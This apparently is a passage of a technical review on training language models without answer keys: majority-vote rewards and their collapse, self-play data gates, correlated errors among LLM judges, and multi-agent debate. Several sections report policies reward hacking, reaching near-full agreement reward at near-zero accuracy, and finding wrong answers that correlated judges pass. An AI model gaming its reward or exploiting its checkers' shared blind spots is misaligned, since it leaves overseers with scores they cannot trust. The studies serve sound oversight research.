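This works only while the mistakes in a batch are unrelated. If a batch held 50 questions about successive percentage changes, and the policy answered all of them as if an equal percentage increase and decrease cancel out, the wrong votes would add up. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions and when training repeats the same problems often enough for their errors to accumulate.

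Ground truth was still the better reward. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, training on votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while training on ground truth raised it to 84.5 per cent. The analysis stops at step 20, hundreds of steps before the collapse on DAPO, and by then errors were already adding up slightly faster than expected by chance. All the training runs used one Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues therefore explain the early rise well, but their runs are too short to test what happens later.

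### Why one answer spreads to every problem

Ding offers an explanation for the later collapse. Some changes to a model affect all its answers in the same way, such as a slight bias towards answering 0. When the model trains on *N* problems, changes specific to one problem get only 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared bias gets a contribution from every problem. As *N* grows, the model therefore settles more slowly on each problem's majority answer, but the bias grows just as fast. With enough problems, the bias determines the answers before the model can settle on the separate majorities, and the model gives every problem the same answer.

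In Ding's simplified model this happens above a critical number of problems,

*N*c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(*F*\*/*F*)),

where δ is the initial size of the shared bias, λ is how strongly it moves each answer, *F* is the push towards the majority at the start and *F*\* is the strongest that push can be. Suppose every problem starts with a 62 to 38 split, δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.1. The limit is then about 900 problems, and halving λ raises it to about 3,600. If every problem starts with a majority above 79 per cent, small biases die out and the model predicts no collapse, however many problems there are.

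Experiments fit this pattern. Ding cites work by He and colleagues (2026) in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no fall in accuracy when they trained on 30 competition problems. In a small network that Ding trained, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The formula is less reliable as a forecast, because calculations made before training ranked the networks by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse.

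Ding's results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues. A bias towards one answer is an error shared by every problem in the batch, so larger batches can't average it out.

### Loops that write their own problems

A policy that also writes the problems can change what there is to agree about. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to both write and solve problems, using the same kind of program-prediction task as *Absolute Zero*. A data gate filters the tasks that enter the training pool by running each program twice and admitting it only if both runs succeed and give the same output. With the gate off, any readable task gets in.

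The solver earns its reward either by matching the interpreter's output (ground truth) or by agreeing with its other attempts, using the graded rule with 16 attempts. The task writer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the task writer claimed. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, first in Python and then in a toy language.

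| Gate | Task writer's reward relies on | Solver's reward relies on | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Ground truth | Ground truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Ground truth | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Writer's own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Ground truth | Ground truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Writer's own claim | Ground truth | 0.006 | 0.58 |
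| Off | Ground truth | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Writer's own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | *0.14* | *0.53* |

In Python, training worked in every run with the gate, while scores fell almost to zero in every run without it. With the gate on, rewarding the solver for agreement instead of for matching the ground truth lowered scores by only about four points.

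Without the gate, the two kinds of solver failed for different reasons. Solvers rewarded for agreement soon gave the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts, and within about 200 steps their reward was close to 1 while their accuracy was close to 0. Solvers rewarded on ground truth failed because the task writer filled the pool with programs whose output can change from run to run, such as those that depend on the unpredictable order in which Python stores some collections. The interpreter's output for such a program is just one of several possibilities, so the solver learns little from matching it.

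Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable under every reward they tried. But the gate depends on ground truth because it needs a working interpreter to run every program, even though it never gives the solver the right output.

The conclusion also does not carry over easily to other loops. Competition mathematics problems each have one fixed answer, so they already meet the standard the gate enforces, yet training on votes still collapsed on DAPO. Pu and colleagues trained for up to 700 steps, long enough for a similar collapse to appear. They also penalised movement away from the starting model ten times as strongly as Shafayat and colleagues did, which may account for part of the difference.

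### What the toy language adds

The Python results can't show whether agreement itself is harmful, because ambiguous programs could have ruined all four runs without the gate. The toy language removes that possibility because every valid expression has exactly one value. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and the model has never seen it before.

In the toy language, solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse without the gate, with accuracy falling from 0.53 to 0.38 and 0.18. With the gate off, the pool can still contain expressions with no value, such as a division by zero, and a solver can earn full reward by agreeing with itself about those, but ambiguous programs can't have caused the drop. Solvers rewarded on ground truth stayed near their starting accuracy. The claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore holds for Python, where tasks can be ambiguous,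 but not for the toy language, where ground truth prevented collapse.

However, it didn't produce much learning there. Even the gains with the gate on are modest relative to the margin of error, which is several points for each score because the test had only 150 problems. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large for that margin to explain.

Results in the toy language also cast doubt on a surprising finding from Python. With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster when the task writer's reward used ground truth. In the toy language, the run whose task writer used ground truth ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. Pu and colleagues suggest that in Python such a writer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts most easily converge. But they argue elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs,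 which conflicts with this explanation. Both tasks do support the conclusion that ground truth in the task writer's reward doesn't protect a solver that is learning from agreement.

### How much leakage a loop tolerates

A real filter will let some bad tasks through. Pu and colleagues tested this by admitting a fixed share of the programs that failed the gate, in the configuration where neither role's reward used ground truth.

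At 5 per cent leakage, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate validation questions of the same kind fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. Validation accuracy was still 65.1 per cent at 20 per cent leakage, then fell to 0.4 per cent at 40 per cent leakage. This collapse didn't show up on a broader mix of validation questions, where the score at 40 per cent leakage was 32.9 per cent, slightly above its starting level. That score dropped below the starting level only at 70 per cent leakage.

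A developer who relied on a broad benchmark would therefore notice the damage very late. The gap on training tasks reveals it much earlier, but measuring that gap requires ground truth for at least a sample of the tasks.

The timing of leakage may also matter. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed 5 per cent leakage. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 42.0 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent in the strict run. The same leakage from the start had done almost no harm, so either late leakage is more damaging or individual runs vary a good deal.

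Even with a strict gate, learning stalled late in training, when fewer than 1 per cent of the task writer's programs entered the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest bringing in new problems from outside instead.

### Weighting and discounting votes

Other researchers keep the vote but try to make it less decisive. RESTRAIN, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, does this in three ways:

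1. It treats every answer in the group as possibly correct and weights each one according to its share of the votes.
2. If no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes, it gives no rewards and makes all 16 attempts less likely.
3. It gives less weight to problems on which the starting model disagreed with itself, using a measurement taken once before training.

If the weights in the jacket example equal the vote shares, the seven votes for $96 cancel most of the effect of the nine for $100. The adjusted rewards shrink from +0.88 and −1.13 to +0.11 and −0.14, about an eighth of their original size, but they still favour $100.

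The slower push seems to help a great deal. In the six-test comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0 per cent, against 51.4 for ground truth and 42.2 for plain voting. It came so close to ground truth largely because it did better on the two tests that go beyond mathematics. On the four mathematics tests, it averaged 46.1 per cent, against 49.0 for ground truth and 40.0 for plain voting. On a second model, it closed a little over half of the gap between plain voting and ground truth.

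Removing the vote weighting caused training to collapse, and accuracy dropped sharply when the penalty was too large or applied to too many problems. A developer would still need a small set of problems with known answers to find good settings.

*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives more weight to votes from attempts in which the model was confident, and makes smaller updates on problems where nearly all the attempts agree. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the problems from three mathematics tests, without the answers. Plain voting raised its average accuracy on those tests from 33 to 52 per cent, and their method raised it to about 54. Training on the true answers gave 79 per cent, but that figure partly reflects memorised answers, because the model was tested on the same problems it trained on.

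Changing the reward can also stop the votes from becoming unanimous. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found that a fixed bonus for rare answers prevents collapse if it is added before the reward is divided by the standard deviation, but not if it is added afterwards. But avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ding's bonus for variety across a whole batch stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, yet a different shared bias took over and accuracy still suffered.

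None of these methods can distinguish a confident wrong majority from a confident right one. Wang and colleagues argue that this is generally impossible without outside supervision, and designed their own reweighting method to address only errors from small samples. It matched or beat the best earlier voting method in 24 of 30 tests, but it still treats the wrong answer as correct when most of a model's attempts are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds outside evidence by giving more weight to votes that pass a check with an external tool. For the jacket question, a short program that computes the price could give the seven correct answers enough weight to outvote the nine wrong ones.

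## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Taking a majority vote among one model's answers to a question can't expose a mistake that the model makes most of the time. A second model might, and developers often pick a critic or judge from another company on the assumption that it fails on different questions. Several teams have tested this assumption and found that models from different companies share many more mistakes than they would by chance.

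### How much error two models share

Suppose two models check the same set of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the second a share *p*₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share that both accept as

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap that comes from failing on the same claims. The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, so it holds for any two models.

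With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the first term is 0.005 and the two square roots multiply to about 0.065. The result then depends on ρ:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the better model's mistakes that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

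If one model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, both can be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. Because their error rates differ, the correlation between their errors can't exceed 0.69. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, so two pairs of models with these same error rates can differ tenfold in how many mistakes get past both.

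The two middle rows use averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In this example, switching to a model from a different family cuts the shared error by about a quarter if the new model is equally accurate. If it wrongly accepts 8 per cent of false claims instead of 5, the shared error is back at 2.9 per cent.

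### How often models pick the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, measuring how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

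Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and the measure treats them all alike. Whatever the cause, a judge that picks the same wrong option as the policy will pass the policy's answer.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much different factors affect how often two models agree on errors, holding the other factors fixed. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised the rate of agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6. On the smaller one, a shared developer raised it by only 2.2 points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often, compared with 5 points on the larger leaderboard.

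Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with a different measure:

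similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability, across all questions, that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right on 70 per cent of four-option questions. By chance, both would be right 49 per cent of the time and both would pick the same wrong option 3 per cent of the time, which makes 52 per cent. If they actually agree 76 per cent of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5, on a scale where unrelated models score 0.

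Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend held in all 14 subjects of one test and in most tasks of another. Both studies are from 2025, so neither covers today's strongest models.

### Judges favour models that resemble them

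Models acting as judges also tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good models tend to resemble good judges, but with accuracy held fixed it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

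In one example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent. The judges had to reply with a single digit and no reasoning, which may have made them more lenient than a judge that works out its own answer first.

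A judge that answers the question itself before grading will still pass any mistake it shares with the policy. Kim and colleagues simulated such judges by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. As a training reward, such a judge would push a policy away from correct answers that the judge couldn't find.

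Similar models may also have less to teach each other. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the smaller models' 79.2. Gains tended to be larger where the two models' mistakes differed more (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). However, similarity varied mostly from task to task and little between pairs on the same task, so the result is better evidence of which tasks benefit from this training than of which teacher to choose.

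### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers might try to compensate for correlated judges by adding more of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

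The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2,

where *k* is the number of judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The first five judges already provide about 2.0.

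Kohli repeated the experiment on two other sets of sentences and on RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two replies. The last column below gives the accuracy Kohli predicted for a panel whose members had the same individual strengths but made mistakes independently.

| Test | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
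| Second sentence set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Third sentence set | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched the panel on the first test and beat it on the other three. But identifying the best judge requires an answer key, and using a panel protects against choosing a bad one. On the main test, the panel beat the average judge by about 4.5 points.

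More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which again requires an answer key, raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent on the main test. A method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes lowered it to 70.7 per cent. Across all four tests, these two methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the predicted accuracy. A third method, which also accounted for the correlations, closed 21 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on the third sentence set.

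Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they might seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the main test, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. The panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors on the main test more alike and reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes.

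Model family also made little difference. Judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs had judges from two different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel of seven was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes.

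Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. By Kohli's formula, the three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Surprising events raise the correlation because they cause every forecaster to err at once, but correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

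### Does a different family reduce shared error?

Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of model family directly. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion weights, and five datasets of fixed claims, such as statements about numbers and answers to reading questions. They took each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "yes" and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to separate true claims from false ones. They compared families using two types of probe.

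| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| First probe: correlation between errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| First probe: false claims both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Second probe: correlation between errors | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Second probe: false claims both accept | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but the shared error rose slightly with the second. This was partly because two of the five families contributed only one model each. Those two models appear only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average. Without them, the shared error still fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with the first probe and stayed at 8.4 per cent with the second. The drop with the first probe disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

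The gain is small because about half of the shared error came from the formula's first term, *p*₁*p*₂, which depends only on accuracy. Pairing models from different families left that term almost unchanged and reduced the second by at most about one percentage point. Shared error in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so which two models are paired matters far more than whether they come from different families.

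Reading the models' internal activity also reduced shared error, from 13.3 per cent with yes-or-no answers to 9.1 per cent with the first probe. Nearly all of the reduction came from better accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the yes-or-no answers.

### A test that needs no answer key

Measuring shared error normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without that knowledge:

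1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might put 61 below 72 and its opposite might put 61 above 72.
2. Ask both models about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both models accept both claims. Each model has then contradicted itself, and both have accepted the false claim, whichever one it is.

The resulting rate is a guaranteed minimum for the shared error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test detects only those 6 of the 10 shared errors.

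The test misses these errors because they are consistent. Take the claims "the jacket now costs less than $100" and "the jacket now costs $100 or more". Two models that both treat equal percentage changes as cancelling out will reject the first and accept the second. Neither model contradicts itself, so the test finds nothing. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the models' verdicts alone can never reveal such a case, because the verdicts would be the same if the other claim were true.

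How much shared error the test detects depends on the models. It detected between 71 and 98 per cent of the shared error in yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset, but largely because the models were biased towards answering yes. Correcting for that bias lowered the range to between 30 and 78 per cent. On the worst dataset, 37 per cent of what both models in a typical pair accepted was false, and the test could confirm, without an answer key, that at least 11 per cent was. The test detects less error in more consistent models, so training models to avoid contradictions would improve their results on the test without necessarily correcting their mistakes.

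The test also fails if both claims in a supposed pair of opposites are true or both are false. Many answers, such as a summary of a report, have no clear opposite.

The probes' confidence can help find some of the errors that the test misses. Using the first type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues reviewed the tenth of jointly accepted claims about which the probes were least certain. They found that 23 per cent were false, compared with 10 per cent of a random selection. However, training the probes requires labelled examples, and a false claim that the probes jointly accept with high confidence would still be among the last to be reviewed.

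### Why the errors coincide

Developers train their models on overlapping text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's output. All three practices could lead different models to make the same mistakes, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. None of the studies above varied the initial training text while holding everything else fixed, so the role of shared data remains a plausible guess.

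Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models tuned to follow instructions than among untuned ones. For example, the similarity between a Falcon model and a Llama model was 0.04 before such tuning and 0.17 after it. They suggest that this is because developers use similar tuning data. A Falcon model with a different internal design, called Mamba, had a similarity of only 0.07 to the same tuned Llama model. Goel and colleagues think that design matters less than training, but this comparison, which includes only one Mamba model, doesn't rule out some effect of design. Hard questions explain little of the rise in similarity with accuracy, since similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest ones.

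The most direct evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The clearest experiment tested particle physics classifiers, not language models. In all 30 pairs tested in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a classifier trained by a teacher model repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same classifier trained without one.

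Student language models don't always learn their teachers' mistakes. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes teachers with a planted fault that made them cut a list short in 48 or 78 per cent of samples. Students trained with forward KL, an objective that pushes them to cover everything the teacher might write, showed the fault in 25 and 63 per cent of samples. Students trained with reverse KL, which mainly penalises them for writing what the teacher wouldn't, showed it in none.

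Distillation also affects which models a judge favours. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how strongly judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model. The bias score was 23.6 per cent when the text came from the judge itself, 8.9 per cent when it came from another model in the same series, and 2.8 per cent when it came from a different series in the same family. These scores measure favouritism, so they don't show that the models make the same mistakes.

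### What mixing families does buy

The clearest benefit of using a different model as the critic is that the policy no longer checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's. This was true even though the models weren't told who had written each answer, and after adjusting for how lenient each judge was.

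Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most when the two models came from different families, and that the benefit shrank as the models' solutions became more alike. They suggest that when a reasoning model checks its own answer, it mostly repeats work it has already done. Qwen3 models checked themselves while solving in 96 per cent of their answers, compared with only 1 to 2 per cent for older Llama and Qwen models. Checking helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

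These results look more favourable to mixing models than those of Gorbett and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Lu and colleagues had models check solutions written by other models, and a model may be persuaded by reasoning similar to its own. Gorbett and colleagues used short, fixed claims that contain no such reasoning.

A second model family can also find errors that the first overlooks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by a Claude model. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker reviewer from another company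 did no better than the original model.

Measuring how two models' errors differ therefore makes more sense than relying on their names. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from Google's Gemma family shared at least as many errors with a Qwen judge as a Qwen auditor did. Across six set-ups, the one whose errors least resembled those of the judge it replaced gained 10 points, compared with 3 for the one whose errors were most similar.

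*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) presents a way to estimate how different two models are without using an answer key. The method compresses the models' replies to the same open-ended prompts, first separately and then together. The more space is saved by compressing them together, the more structure the replies share. Among 38 models, pairs with less shared structure were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Under majority vote, panels of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels.

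All these checks used models that stayed fixed while the researchers measured them. Even the students that Goel and colleagues trained learned once from a fixed set of labels. In a training loop, the policy can search for answers that both checkers accept. Suppose two checkers jointly accept 2.2 per cent of wrong answers, as in the example with a correlation of 0.26, and the policy tries 32 different wrong answers to a question. If each answer independently has that 2.2 per cent chance of passing, at least one will pass about half the time. Even if the checkers' errors were uncorrelated, at least one would pass about 15 per cent of the time.

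Training then makes the answers that passed more common, so the shared error grows. This happened when Zhou trained a policy against a panel of models from three families. A correlation measured before training can help a developer choose a second model, but they would have to measure shared error again on the policy's latest answers.

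## Does discussion between models correct errors or spread them?

The panels in the previous section voted without seeing one another's answers. If the models read each other's reasoning before voting, a model that had worked out $96 for the jacket could show the others why $100 is wrong. It could also give up its correct answer after seeing that the others disagree. Researchers usually call this exchange multi-agent debate, which is different from debate training.

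### What discussion adds to a vote

Du, Li and colleagues set out the standard method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of a model, called agents, first answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer. After one or more rounds, a majority vote among the latest answers gives the result.

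Voting alone usually beats a single answer, so discussion should be compared with a vote on the agents' first answers. Studies that make this comparison disagree. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents with four models and three sets of mathematics problems. Discussion beat voting in all 12 combinations of model and problem set, by about four points on average. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) used five agents and seven tests, ranging from arithmetic to medicine and common sense, and found that voting did better overall.

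| Average accuracy over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five agents, five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen scored higher on average with voting than with two rounds of discussion, but only because of arithmetic, where voting scored 99 per cent and discussion 76. On the other six tests, discussion averaged 73.4 per cent and voting 73.2. Llama scored higher with voting even when arithmetic was excluded. Longer discussions lowered the average for both models.

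The baselines may explain part of the conflict. A vote among three answers is easier to beat than a vote among five. Three agents who discuss for two rounds also write at least six answers, and Subramaniam and colleagues didn't compare their method with a vote among six. Their agents also read a summary of the other answers instead of the full text, which seemed to help.

Adding more agents doesn't clearly improve accuracy. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), seven agents that talked until a majority agreed scored 82.6 per cent on a hard knowledge test, compared with 82.8 per cent for one agent. On questions about legal contracts, the seven agents scored 80.2 per cent, compared with 83.4 per cent for one agent, and generated almost six times as much text.

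### Why accuracy can stay the same from round to round

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which an agent's belief is a tally of answers. Suppose each of five agents starts with a tally of 3 for $96, the correct answer, and 2 for $100. Each agent picks an answer at random in proportion to its tally, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. After each round, it adds one to the tally for every answer it has seen, including its own.

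If *X* of the five agents answer $96, every agent's belief in $96 becomes

(3 + *X*) / (5 + 5).

When four agents answer $96, the belief rises to 0.7, and when only two do, it falls to 0.5. On average *X* is 3, so the average new belief is 6/10, the same as before. In general, if an agent's tally adds up to *S*, its belief in the right answer is *p* and it sees *N* answers from agents with the same belief, its expected new belief is

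(*Sp* + *Np*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*.

Discussion between models helps on some questions and hurts on others, and the two effects cancel. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale, because the expected next value always equals the current one.

In this example, discussion makes a majority vote less accurate. Before any discussion, the chance that at least three of the five agents are right is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68 per cent. After one round, each agent is still right 60 per cent of the time on average, but all five now share the same tally, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and a vote is right about 67 per cent of the time. If the agents talked until they always agreed, a vote would be no more accurate than a single agent, at 60 per cent.

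The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that an agent reads answers from agents that, on average, believe in the right answer as strongly as it does. This is automatically true when identical agents all see each other. The second is that every answer counts equally, whatever argument comes with it. An agent that answers $96 because "20 per cent of $120 is $24" adds one vote, and so does an agent that answers $100 because "the percentages cancel".

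In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round. Qwen's arithmetic is a likely exception, where discussion seems to have made answers worse. The vote after three rounds was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a single agent.

### When one good argument can beat the majority

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that supports the opposite conclusion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents the two results together. In Hu's model, each response is evidence about the hidden idea that produced it, and an agent considers how probable all the responses would be under each possible idea.

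In the jacket example, the correct idea is that the cut applies to $120, and the wrong idea is that equal percentages cancel. Suppose one agent writes out the calculation that leads to $96, and this text is 50 times as probable under the correct idea as under the wrong one. Four other agents answer $100 with little explanation, and each of their answers is twice as probable under the wrong idea. Together, those four answers favour the wrong idea by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. An agent that starts out undecided will therefore favour $96 by 50 to 16, or about three to one, even though four of the five agents answered $100.

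Hu and colleagues assume that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the correct idea better than any other, and that once the hidden idea is known, a response doesn't depend on the question or the earlier discussion. Under these and some milder conditions, discussion is more likely than the initial vote to produce the right answer. But this advantage can be fragile. If each $100 answer were three times as probable under the wrong idea, the four together would favour that idea by 81 to 1 and outweigh the calculation.

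The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from each other. Yoa and colleagues describe a neutral regime, in which agents only exchange opinions of equal weight, and a corrective regime, in which good responses carry extra weight. Which regime applies depends on whether correct reasoning influences real models more than incorrect reasoning does.

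Some results suggest that discussion can correct errors. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), pairs of different models exchanged feedback once on questions about social norms. In 19 of 21 settings, individual models were more accurate after this exchange than when they answered alone. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) found that when a strong and a weaker model discussed a question, the outcome moved towards the stronger model's answer. This suggests that some answers influence the outcome more than others.

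Yoa and colleagues propose starting a discussion only when it is likely to help. One agent, the leader, answers alone and consults others, one at a time, if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest that it is unsure. They report accuracy on a par with full discussion for about 1.3 times the text of a single agent. They also prove that accuracy rises by at least

P(leader unsure) × P(a consulted agent has a good response) × the improvement such a response brings.

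With values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the gain would be 3 points. But the proof assumes that when none of the agents the leader consults has a good response, the leader does no worse than it would alone. That assumption fails if the leader can abandon a right answer after seeing wrong ones from other agents.

### How groups settle on wrong answers

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often groups of models settle on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered 4,158 ten-option questions in eight subjects, then discussed them for three rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. On 469 of those (23.9 per cent), they unanimously settled on a wrong answer. The share ranged from 12.1 per cent in mathematics to 34.8 per cent in law.

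The models ended 586 discussions unanimously agreed on a wrong answer, about one in seven of all unanimous results. This count includes questions on which they had agreed on a wrong answer from the start. Wrong answers may already have been in the majority on many of the other questions before discussion, so the figures don't show how many errors the discussion caused. In the same study, discussion followed by a vote was more accurate than a vote alone. Discussion can therefore correct more errors than it creates and still remove the disagreement that would have warned a user about the remaining ones.

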